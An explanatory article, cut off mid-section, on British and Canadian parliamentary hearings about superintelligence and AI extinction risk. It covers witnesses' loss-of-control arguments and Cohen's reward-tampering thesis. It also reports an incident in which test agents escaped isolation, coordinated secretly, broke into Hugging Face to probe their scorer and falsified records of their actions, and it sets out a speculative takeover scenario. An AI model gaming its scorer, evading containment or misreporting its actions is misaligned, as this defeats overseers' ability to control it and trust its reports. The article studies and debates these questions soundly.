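# Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence and AI extinction risk since 2023

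## What can a parliamentary hearing do, and what is the claim about superintelligence?

Since January 2023, university researchers, campaigners and former employees of companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) have told parliamentary committees in the United Kingdom and Canada that AI more capable than humans could escape human control and cause human extinction. One British inquiry, on human rights, later recommended a ban. Witnesses can tell a committee almost anything and committees can recommend what they like, but governments need not accept any of it. It therefore matters whether a statement in the record comes from a witness, a committee or a government.

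### The claim

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that would outperform humans across all relevant domains. The House of Lords Library, the research service for members of Britain's upper house, described it as hypothetical in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. Frontier AI is a more modest term for the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time.

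The argument centres on loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report classes this as a malfunction and covers the deliberate misuse of AI in a separate chapter. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chaired the team behind the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to help guide it.

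Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breaks into a hospital's network. If a criminal gang told it to, this is misuse. The agent did what its user wanted, and the police can look for the gang. Now suppose the agent's owner had asked only for a billing report, but the agent broke in to get more computing power and then copied itself to other machines faster than anyone could delete the copies. This is loss of control, because no person wanted the break-in or can stop it.

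The Lords Library distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque, or because they trust it too much. In the active kind, the system itself undermines supervision. This could happen because someone deliberately designed the system to be hard to stop, or because the system is misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. A misaligned system might, for instance, hide what it can do by underperforming on safety tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

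Some writers also use a much lower threshold for loss of control than Bengio's team. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts developers as having lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, even if they could still switch it off. Two witnesses in the same session can therefore use "loss of control" to mean events of very different severity.

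Even the more serious kind of loss of control does not necessarily kill anyone. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk is broader and also includes a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects that leaves survivors. According to the Lords Library, how much damage an uncontrolled system could do depends on its powers and objectives. The experts who call the danger existential are thinking of a system that was given, or seized, control of things like weapons or financial systems.

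The last part of the argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. It matters mainly because of speed. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, AI systems might go from controllable to uncontrollable in less time than a parliament needs to pass a bill. Bengio and his co-writers treat this as one of several possibilities for the years to 2030, along with progress slowing or continuing at its present rate.

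People who accept the whole argument still disagree about the remedy. A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, with or without conditions for lifting it. A moratorium is a halt for a set time or until developers meet stated conditions.

### Who has endorsed it, and where experts disagree

The best-known endorsement is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), also signed, but leaders of Meta did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I.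 Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at release. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US Congress.

Witnesses and members often cite this sentence. It shows that by mid-2023 the worry it expresses had support among the field's most eminent scientists and the people running its largest companies. It gives no probability or date, proposes no law, and does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. Someone who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen could have signed it sincerely.

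The Lords Library reported that experts agreed the AI systems of the time could not undermine human control. Some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need, and the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), found in December 2025 that some of those abilities were improving. But nobody knew how quickly they would advance, or whether a system that had them would use them. So experts disagreed about when active loss of control would become a significant risk, and some doubted that it ever would. The Library also recorded a separate debate over whether superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence.

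The agreement is the part of this account most likely to become outdated, because it was about the systems of 2025 and the argument was always about later ones.

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and had a result that would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean a low probability. Deception had the broadest support. The two available studies of replication pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence on situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) leaned negative. No study did well on whether its result would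 hold in real-world conditions.

Three of the paper's six authors list the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, among their affiliations, which makes the lukewarm grade more interesting. The paper covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which it describes as a generation behind the frontier.

### How a hearing works in London

A committee is a group of legislators that takes evidence and reports. In the UK Parliament, committees that investigate are called select committees. Their members come from several parties and may be MPs, peers (members of the House of Lords) or, on a joint committee, both. The Institute for Government's *Select committees* notes that ministers and others on the government payroll cannot sit on them. Each government department has a Commons committee that scrutinises its work. Lords committees take on broader subjects or spend up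 to a year on a single issue, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*.

The committee picks the subject and the witnesses. Anyone may send in written evidence, and members often choose whom to question from those submissions. Witnesses then give oral evidence in person or by video, and the committee publishes a transcript. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) tells witnesses to expect up to two hours of questions, usually with no opening statement and never with slides. Staff will tell witnesses informally beforehand what members are likely to ask. An invitation shows only that members thought a person worth hearing.

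A select committee has the formal power to "send for persons, papers and records", but in practice it relies on goodwill and the threat of bad publicity. The power does not cover MPs, peers or ministers, and the Institute for Government adds that committees have no matching power to enforce it. The Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* explains that if a witness defies a formal order, the committee can ask the whole House to order attendance. Under parliamentary privilege, nobody can base civil or criminal proceedings on what witnesses tell the committee, which must matter to anyone who has left an AI company with a confidentiality agreement.

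After its hearings, the committee usually publishes a report with conclusions and recommendations. The government has undertaken to reply in writing within two months where possible, but it often takes longer. This reply, called the government response, need not accept any recommendation. Elections delay the process further, because Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves. One Commons report on governing AI appeared in May 2024, and the response came in January 2025 from a different government.

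### How a hearing works in Ottawa

Canadian standing committees do much the same job, with some differences that affect the transcripts. Members give the clerk lists of suggested witnesses and the committee chooses from them, according to the House of Commons of Canada. Each witness, or the organisation sending one, then gets a few minutes for an opening statement. Witnesses in Ottawa can therefore open with a prepared warning about extinction, while in London a member will generally have to ask for it.

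In Ottawa, the same committees also examine and amend bills. At Westminster, separate committees do that work, as the Hansard Society's *Select Committees* (2019) points out. A witness in Ottawa may therefore be commenting on the text of a bill, and members can propose a change to it the same month.

A Canadian committee can summon almost anyone in Canada, but not members of Parliament or senators. The House of Commons of Canada's *Committee Powers* sets out two further limits: a committee cannot summon a person who is in another country, and only the full House can punish a refusal. The first is a serious constraint on hearings about superintelligence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the United States.

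A report gives the committee's collective view, and members who disagree may append a dissenting opinion. The government must respond only if the committee or the Senate requests it. The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Preparing Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Reports* (2023) give it 120 days to respond to a House committee and 150 to respond to the Senate. Missing the deadline could bring a charge of contempt of Parliament. This makes the duty stricter than the British one, but the government decides the form of its response and may send a general letter. The duty ends if Parliament is dissolved.

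In both countries, changing the law requires both Houses to pass a bill and the bill to receive royal assent, so a hearing or report cannot change the law by itself. A Canadian committee can amend a bill, but the amendment goes back to the House, which can reject it.

### Debates, questions and bills

News stories often confuse hearings with other parliamentary proceedings. A debate has no witnesses. Members make speeches, and a minister usually replies. The Lords hold some debates in Grand Committee, which can be mistaken for a hearing but is open to any peer and takes no evidence. An oral question is shorter than a debate. A member puts a question to a minister, who answers immediately and then takes follow-ups.

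Speakers in these exchanges tend to repeat the same material. In the Lords on 26 January 2026, a peer quoted AISI's remark that unintended behaviour by AI could, in a worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). The remark came up again three days later in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Repeating it adds no evidence for the claim, but does suggest that more members are paying attention.

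A private member's bill is a bill introduced by a member who is not a minister. Unlike a speech or a report, it can become law, but it seldom does without government support. Members often introduce one to force a debate.

### The AI Security Institute

Members quote the AI Security Institute (AISI) and argue about its powers throughout the British parliamentary record. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities. One of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems undermining human control, and another funds research into keeping them aligned with human intentions. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described its role as building an evidence base on emerging risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

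AISI tests models only if their developers agree, and it is not a regulator. In January 2025 the government said it intended to make AISI a statutory body, meaning one with a basis in an Act of Parliament, and that it would consult on legislation.

### Timeline

| Date | Body | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Oral evidence from Oxford researchers on AI and extinction |
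| 16 May 2023 | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Hearing with Sam Altman |
| 25 July 2023 | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Hearing with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| 31 August 2023 | House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Interim report on the governance of AI |
| 1 December 2023 | House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee | Report, *Proceed with Caution* |
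| 2 February 2024 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Report on large language models and generative AI |
| February 2024 | House of Commons of Canada industry committee | Oral evidence from Yoshua Bengio on Bill C-27 |
| 28 May 2024 | House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Final report on the governance of AI |
| 6 January 2025 | Parliament of Canada | End of the session, and with it of Bill C-27 |
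| 10 January 2025 | UK government | Response to the Commons report of May 2024 |
| July 2025 | Joint Committee on Human Rights (UK) | Start of inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI |
| 3 December 2025 | House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Oral evidence from the technology secretary, Liz Kendall |
| 10 December 2025 | House of Commons, Westminster Hall | Debate on AI safety |
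| 8 January 2026 | House of Lords, Grand Committee | Short debate on keeping advanced AI safe and controllable |
| 26 January 2026 | House of Lords | Oral question on superintelligent AI |
| 29 January 2026 | House of Lords | Debate touching on loss of control |
| October 2026 | House of Commons committee | Oral evidence from former employees, AI companies and officials |

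## How do witnesses argue that humans could lose control of AI, and how do other witnesses answer?

Witnesses answer the question in front of them, so the whole argument seldom comes up in one piece at a hearing. Put together from several sessions, it has five parts:

1. People can build AI systems more capable than humans, perhaps soon.
2. Such systems would pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
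3. Nobody knows how to control them.
4. Competition keeps developers from stopping.
5. The result could be human extinction.

A critic needs to refute only one of these claims. The sceptics who testified in London mostly doubted that superintelligence was near, or that the idea made sense. The MPs who pushed back more often asked why nobody could just switch it off.

Most of the argument is in two hearings. For *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the Commons Science and Technology Committee heard from two Oxford researchers on 25 January 2023. They were Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning (Exeter College uses the name Maike; the transcript has Michael). For *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard on 17 December 2025 from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University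 of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school.

### Can people build AI that outperforms humans?

Cohen called AI superhuman if it could beat people across a broad range of tasks, which let him avoid defining intelligence. To argue that such AI was possible, he noted that people had denied heavier-than-air flight could work even though they could see birds flying. Humans are likewise a working example of an intelligent agent, and he saw no reason to think they were the best possible. Osborne agreed that AI at least as capable as humans might arrive this century but did not think it was imminent.

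Cohen admitted that this argument establishes very little about when superhuman AI might arrive. He saw a small chance that it would arrive within five years and some chance that it would take 60. He thought governments should prepare for the early end of that range, because if it came early and nobody had prepared, it would be too late.

Yampolskiy was far more definite. He cited prediction markets, where people bet on future events, for the estimate that AI would be able to do any useful work of an online employee by some point between 2027 and 2030. He expected recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence soon after that. He thought 90% was a reasonable probability for this timetable, but did not make clear which steps the figure covered.

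Forecasts like this have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Osborne reminded MPs that Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that radiologists would soon be out of work, and that Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars within a year for about seven years. Mollick noted that in 2022 the best forecasters in a tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%. Two companies' systems did it in 2025. Hinton's error was partly about how fast hospitals would adopt the technology. Yampolskiy distinguished adoption from whether a technology exists, which is mostly what matters for loss of control.

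Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, made a more basic objection in September 2023, in the opening session of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry. He said that no form of universal intelligence "can ever dominate", because human intelligence is only one form among others. In his view, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had reconstructed human language from an enormous amount of human data. If he is right, it isn't obvious what "more capable than humans" means. But Cohen's definition still mostly works, because to be dangerous a system only needs to beat people at the tasks that determine who controls things.

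Mollick's version of the doubt is harder to answer. He and his colleagues use the phrase "jagged frontier" for the way AI is unexpectedly good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. He thought a jagged general intelligence was more likely, one that would be very good at some things but too weak at others to replace human work completely. Such weaknesses might save people in a conflict with AI, or they might be in areas that don't affect the outcome.

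A week after Lawrence's evidence, the Communications and Digital Committee heard from Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Blunsom did not think language models posed an existential risk serious enough to need a national response like the one to climate change or nuclear proliferation. Russell largely agreed about the models available then. He called them a piece of the puzzle and said the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world.

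Russell explained the gap with AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go by planning 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot sends commands to its motors a thousand times a second, so planning 70 steps ahead covers less than a tenth of a second. Humans can plan much further ahead because they plan in layers. For example, a person decides to attend a committee meeting before working out which foot to move first. Russell said that many groups were trying to give machines the ability to plan this way, and that he couldn't be certain it would take more than 20 years.

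Legislators could check this, unlike most of what witnesses said about timing. By July 2026, in an incident described below, AI agents were carrying on joint projects for days at a time. They worked inside computers, a much easier setting than the physical world, but this was well beyond what the models Blunsom was discussing could do.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, made the most recent sceptical case on 14 April 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). She told MPs that "we have time", because AI was not moving as fast as Silicon Valley claimed, and that companies "cry wolf all the time". Anthropic had just described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release, and OpenAI had said much the same of an early GPT model in 2019. Hall said there was some real caution in these warnings, but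 also a huge amount of marketing.

Her suspicion is a good reason to discount what companies say about their own products. It is a weaker objection to Russell's point about planning, which anyone could test without relying on a company's claims. Lawrence, who sat beside her, called AI one of the most transformative technologies people were ever likely to see. Nobody asked either of them about controlling superintelligence, so their evidence can't settle whether humans could control it.

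### Why would it pursue goals that nobody intended?

Osborne told MPs that AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want", and illustrated this with a story about a dog in Paris in 1908. The dog got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and another when it rescued a second child. Soon it was rescuing children every other day, and an investigation found that it was pushing them in.

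When Tracey Crouch asked him about risks to users, Cohen gave an example of a trainer losing control of the rewards. A dog trained with treats learns to do whatever brings a treat, which means doing what the trainer wants as long as the trainer holds the bag. If the dog finds the treat cupboard, it can feed itself and no longer has to obey. Cohen then described going into the woods to train a bear the same way, and said that if the trainer held back treats when it misbehaved, the bear would probably take the bag by force.

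The training method is the same throughout. What changes is the animal's ability to get at the supply.

Cohen said that developers train AI by giving it positive feedback for good results. A system too weak to interfere with the feedback has to do the task to get it, but a system that can gain power in the world could instead take over the process that produces the feedback. He argued that its algorithm would favour doing so, which makes good behaviour in a weak system poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. After taking over, the strong system would use as much energy as it could to secure its reward, leaving none for humans. He was referring to this risk when he said that superhuman AI "could kill everyone".

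The example simplifies a technical argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They analysed an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. A large reward is meant to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. They found that the agent may instead conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward, and that no observation can prove this conclusion wrong.

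The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates this with an agent whose camera registers a reward when a human smiles. The reward could come from people smiling or from the camera detecting a smile, and both explanations fit everything the agent has seen so far. To find out which is right, it glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. The reward still arrives, so the agent concludes that it comes from the camera. From then on it has a reason to get rid of anyone who might remove the photograph, and to keep building defences against ever more remote threats, such as a comet. It can always use more energy for this, and eventually people don't have enough left to grow food.

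All this depends on six assumptions. Cohen lists them in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and considers how each might fail.

| Assumption about a very advanced agent | How Cohen thinks it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human | He sees little room for failure |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result | Its designers keep it close to imitating people |
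| It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that the reward signal is itself the goal | It has only ever dealt with a small artificial world, such as chess |
| It can test that idea cheaply | It cares only about the near future, so the test costs too much of its time |
| It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, given enough possible actions | Its designers seal it in a box with its human operator |
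| It can probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | He seriously doubts that this would fail |

The usual objection is that a system trained by reward need not pursue reward. Human brains learn partly through dopamine, yet most people don't spend their lives trying to maximise it. Cohen replies that people also have innate drives, so they are a bad model of a pure reward learner. He imagines an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to work out where the points come from and go after them. This shows that a good general learner must be able to pursue reward deliberately. He also claims that the agent would find the same strategy effective everywhere else, which a reasonable person could reject.

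Cohen also told the Science and Technology Committee that the danger came specifically from agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. A system that only makes predictions, or only imitates people, should be safe from this failure. Chatbots are a mixed case. Russell told the Lords that a chatbot first learns from a large amount of text, and then a human trainer in effect says "Bad dog" when it gives a forbidden answer. The first stage is close to imitation, and the second is much more like training with treats. Cohen's argument should therefore apply more strongly the more developers train their systems by rewarding success at long tasks.

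The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis leads to the same worry without involving reward. He argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would have practical reasons to pursue similar intermediate ones. People with nothing else in common tend to want money, for example, because it helps with almost any plan. An AI might want computing power for the same reason.

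Even Hall conceded some of this when she told the Business and Trade Committee that nobody could assume the AI now being built would do what people told it to. But she was talking about professional standards and wrong answers, and an AI that makes mistakes is very different from one that tries to take control of its reward.

### Can anyone control it?

Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired the all-party parliamentary group on AI, asked Cohen, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen said that people could do so with the systems of 2023. But he said that a system much smarter than people in every domain would presumably avoid raising suspicion while they could still switch it off, and might copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and changed the subject.

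He gave up a decent point too early, because Cohen's answer works only for a system that is already far ahead of humans. Cohen writes in his essay that merely human-level AI poses no existential risk except by helping to create something more advanced, and that taking over the world appears to be hard. Until a system is far ahead of humans, the off switch is still a safeguard, and the disagreement is about whether people would use it in time.

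Katherine Fletcher suggested regulation that would make AI aware that it depended on people for electricity and repairs. Cohen said that a sufficiently advanced system would treat electrical failures as a problem for its goals, but he was less confident that anyone could write such regulation.

When Baroness Lawrence of Clarendon asked the December 2025 witnesses whether big technology companies could regulate themselves, both said no. Mollick said the companies want to grow and make money, and they can't foresee all the effects of something so general. For example, the people behind ChatGPT had no idea that it would disrupt education. Yampolskiy thought the situation was worse, because even perfectly trustworthy companies could not control what they were developing. He said that no company had published a scientific paper, a patent or even a careful blog post showing how it would keep superintelligence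 under control as the system grew more capable.

A company that had such a method would have good reason to announce it, so the silence is fairly good evidence that no company has one. But he set a very high standard, since engineers might manage to control each new generation of AI without a theory that covers all future ones. No one at the session addressed the key question of whether they could keep doing so.

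Sir Desmond Swayne asked the witnesses how worried they were about superintelligence, on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven. Asked about preparing a bunker, he said that bunkers don't help and that the only chance was not to build superintelligence. Mollick was more sceptical that anyone would develop it and answered "a four or a five", but said this should not discourage the committee from listening to "the 11s".

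Yampolskiy and Mollick agreed on quite a lot, including the value of AI tools for specific purposes. Yampolskiy praised Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, and Mollick wanted public investment in AI tutors. Their recommendations differed more. Yampolskiy asked the committee to call uncontrolled general superintelligence a national security threat and ban its development in the UK, with other countries joining if possible. Under his proposal, research could restart if someone showed how to control it indefinitely. Mollick asked for a body that could follow the latest models closely and make policy quickly, because he thought most harms would be hard to predict.

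The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which later recommended a ban, heard one witness who was certain of the danger and another, Mollick, who differed from him in temperament and expertise but declined to argue with him. Mollick said he had no way of measuring the risk himself.

Witnesses who share the fear have a better-developed disagreement about whether restricting how AI is built would prevent the danger. Cohen thought regulators could prevent it by outlawing certain designs. They could examine the algorithm that produced a model without needing to understand what was happening inside the finished model. Yampolskiy proposed restricting systems by their training data, since a system for biology might need only DNA data while general superintelligence would need nearly everything. He told Lord Murray of Blidworth that this would delay the problem at best.

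Hall was hopeful about testing. She wanted Britain to build an industry that would evaluate AI products before release, and she thought AISI was the best institute of its kind in the world. Three years earlier, Cohen had said that tests would not help much in finding out whether a system would do something truly catastrophic. If he is right that a clever system would behave well until it had a better option, passing a test is only weak evidence that a system is safe.

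Russell wanted to put the burden of proof on the developer. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that nuclear regulators ask for evidence that a design will fail no more than once in a very long period, and that nobody builds the plant without it. He suggested asking AI companies to guarantee that their systems would not replicate themselves, and doubted that the companies could do so. Such a requirement would be much stricter than Hall's scheme, and would amount to a moratorium on any system for which nobody could produce the proof.

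### Why don't developers stop?

Osborne said an arms race had already begun. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google called back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and said it was willing to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI tools. Osborne took this to mean that large companies would abandon safeguards under pressure from a rival.

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether "arms race" was just a metaphor. Osborne said that it was partly literal, since armed forces can use AI to control drones and interpret satellite images, and the country that masters a technology first may gain an enormous advantage. Osborne said that companies have a similar incentive to eliminate the competition, and worried that the winning system might not stop at eliminating competitors. Osborne wanted governments to adopt the precautionary principle and try to gain time. Computer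 Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* reported this part of the session at length but did not mention extinction.

Aaron Bell objected that regulation would have to be global and that nothing would make anyone obey it. Osborne replied that states had regulated the use of nuclear weapons fairly well for several decades, despite the strategic advantage they offered. Osborne thought governments might arrive at a similar framework for advanced AI if they came to see it as comparably dangerous. Cohen asked MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed, and argued that countries would not race to reach it once they all understood what it did.

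Both answers depend on governments agreeing about a danger that experts still dispute. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated limits on them. A more awkward problem with the comparison is that Osborne was talking about the use of nuclear weapons, which several countries have built but never used. The feared catastrophe from superintelligence would come from building it, so an agreement that let countries have it would not help.

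Cohen is much more pessimistic about regulation in his essay than in his testimony. In the essay, he gives at most a 30% chance that every wealthy, livable jurisdiction will outlaw the dangerous kind of agent, and a 20% chance that governments will successfully enforce the ban. He describes these figures as deliberately optimistic. He told MPs that the world could craft such regulation, but did not say how likely he thought that was.

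Yampolskiy hoped that self-interest would help restrain the heads of AI companies, since they can't enjoy the profits if their AI kills everyone, including them. But a company head who thinks that disaster is unlikely, and that a competitor will go ahead anyway, has little to gain by stopping alone.

In April 2026, Lawrence criticised the word "race". He thought it implied one winner and many losers, and encouraged Britain to chase the priorities of big technology companies when citizens needed help with things like health and social care. He compared the mood since ChatGPT to the film *Life of Brian*, in which frightened people will follow any prophet who sounds confident, and repeated the comparison when he looked back on the hearing in *AI Policy's Missing Half* (Lawrence, 2026).

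He also said he wasn't denying that something geopolitical was going on. Hall agreed with him about the word, then described companies that were losing money, had to keep up with richer rivals and were in a race with one another. She called the result "so dangerous". Her testimony supports Osborne's on whether competition pushes developers to go on. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, had told the Communications and Digital Committee in 2023 that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had gone from $20 million to $20 billion over ten years.

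### Would losing control mean extinction?

Cohen's account ends with people losing a competition for energy. Osborne similarly argued that if AI captures what let humans change the face of the earth, it will be as much of a risk to humans as humans have been to other species, such as the dodo. Russell mentioned a system that consumed all the oxygen in the atmosphere or changed the planet's temperature to suit itself. These scenarios assume a system so powerful that nobody can resist it.

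Russell suggested that AI systems talking with hundreds of millions of people might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Brauner (2024), writing in *Science in Parliament*, described how AI systems could manipulate decision-makers and take over the computers behind banks, supply chains and armed forces. He also thought people might hand over control voluntarily, as companies and militaries outsourced more key functions to AI for efficiency.

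The gradual scenarios are easier to believe because they start from things people already do, but they are less likely to end in human extinction. Some people might survive a nuclear war or the handover of human institutions to machines, though either could still be an existential catastrophe.

Bell compared the whole idea to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would accidentally end the universe. Cohen agreed that the two looked alike at first, but he said that closer study by academics had removed the worry about CERN and not the worry about advanced AI. That is true of Cohen and his co-authors, but Blunsom had also looked closely and did not share their worry.

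Yampolskiy declined to describe how a loss of control would end. He argued that a superintelligent system would be as far beyond the smartest human as humans are beyond squirrels, so no human could anticipate what it would do. He may be right, but his argument makes the claim very hard to test. While a committee can examine Cohen's six assumptions one at a time, it can do little with a danger that is by definition beyond human understanding except decide how much it trusts the witness.

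### What do the experiments and the Hugging Face break-in show?

Yampolskiy told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that tests had already shown AI systems lying, trying to escape and resorting to blackmail. Such experiments are some evidence that unintended behaviour is more than speculation. But researchers chose the test situations, often to see whether the behaviour could occur at all, so the doubt Uuk and colleagues raised about real-world conditions applies here too.

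The strongest evidence outside a laboratory came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

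Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had already found out how to produce the right answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had got those answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and some falsified parts of the records of their actions.

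The agents' task was to exploit a piece of software, but they directed enormous effort at the system that scored them. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a textbook example of AI pursuing success at a task in ways nobody intended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

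Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks this reading excuses OpenAI. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy or intent is a convenient way for OpenAI to avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports her, acknowledging that the models were running under reduced safeguards. The incident was therefore a poor test of how well the models could be controlled with the best possible safeguards.

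But her explanation and Cohen's are compatible. Better engineering might well have contained the agents, but the lack of it doesn't explain why they were trying so hard to get at the scorer. And if a leading company did neglect the basics, there is less reason to count on companies to be careful with stronger systems.

None of this came close to causing extinction. Scientific American reported that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and their activity declined when many of their runs ended. This was not a full loss of control under the definition Bengio's team uses, because people regained control. It clearly met the lower threshold used by Uuk and colleagues, since OpenAI had failed to predict or steer what the agents did.

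The investigators said they had more material than they could read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and that some of these agents were unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

One of them, Cotra, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She imagined agents establishing a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company and drawing newer models into it. The company would hand them more and more of its work, until governments and armed forces also depended on them. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Readers questioned how the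 later steps would follow, and the 50% figure assumes that someone knows how much would have to happen before a takeover. The agents in July were not trying to hide from human investigators for the long term, though she thought they easily could have been.

### Why do the stated probabilities differ so much?

No one can count past cases of superintelligence and see how many ended badly, so every probability here is a judgment. Cohen's essay is useful because it shows how he made his. He lists five ways in which humanity might survive and gives each a generous chance:

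- governments outlaw the dangerous kind of AI and enforce the law (20%)
- a smaller group stops everyone else from deploying it, using conventional means or less advanced AI (15%)
- such a group does the same with a very advanced AI of a safer design (13%)
- hardly anyone builds it carelessly, even though they legally could (3%)
- every such system that careless developers build happens to break at least one of his six assumptions (10%)

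These add up to 61%, which leaves at least 39% for catastrophe. Someone who accepted all his reasoning about rewards but gave governments a 50% chance of success would get 9%, a difference that comes mostly from a judgment about governments rather than computer science.

The figures also measure different things. Cohen's estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and sets no deadline for the catastrophe. Yampolskiy's 90% was about when very capable AI would arrive and what it would do to the economy, so it can't be compared with Cohen's 39%. Swayne's scale of one to ten measured worry, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Mollick explained that he was sceptical about superintelligence, but that a chance of world destruction was enough to bring his score to a four or a five.

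## What did Westminster committees make of the warning in 2023 and 2024?

Two Westminster committees heard the warning early and gave it little weight. A Commons committee listed it last among twelve challenges, and a Lords committee called it exaggerated. Yet both wanted more AI legislation than the government of the day was willing to pass.

### Last of twelve challenges

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. During the inquiry it became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, with Greg Clark still as chair. It published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023, having questioned 24 witnesses, including Cohen and Osborne. ChatGPT wrote the report's opening paragraph, which the committee used to show that AI was everywhere but could not yet replace people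 perfectly.

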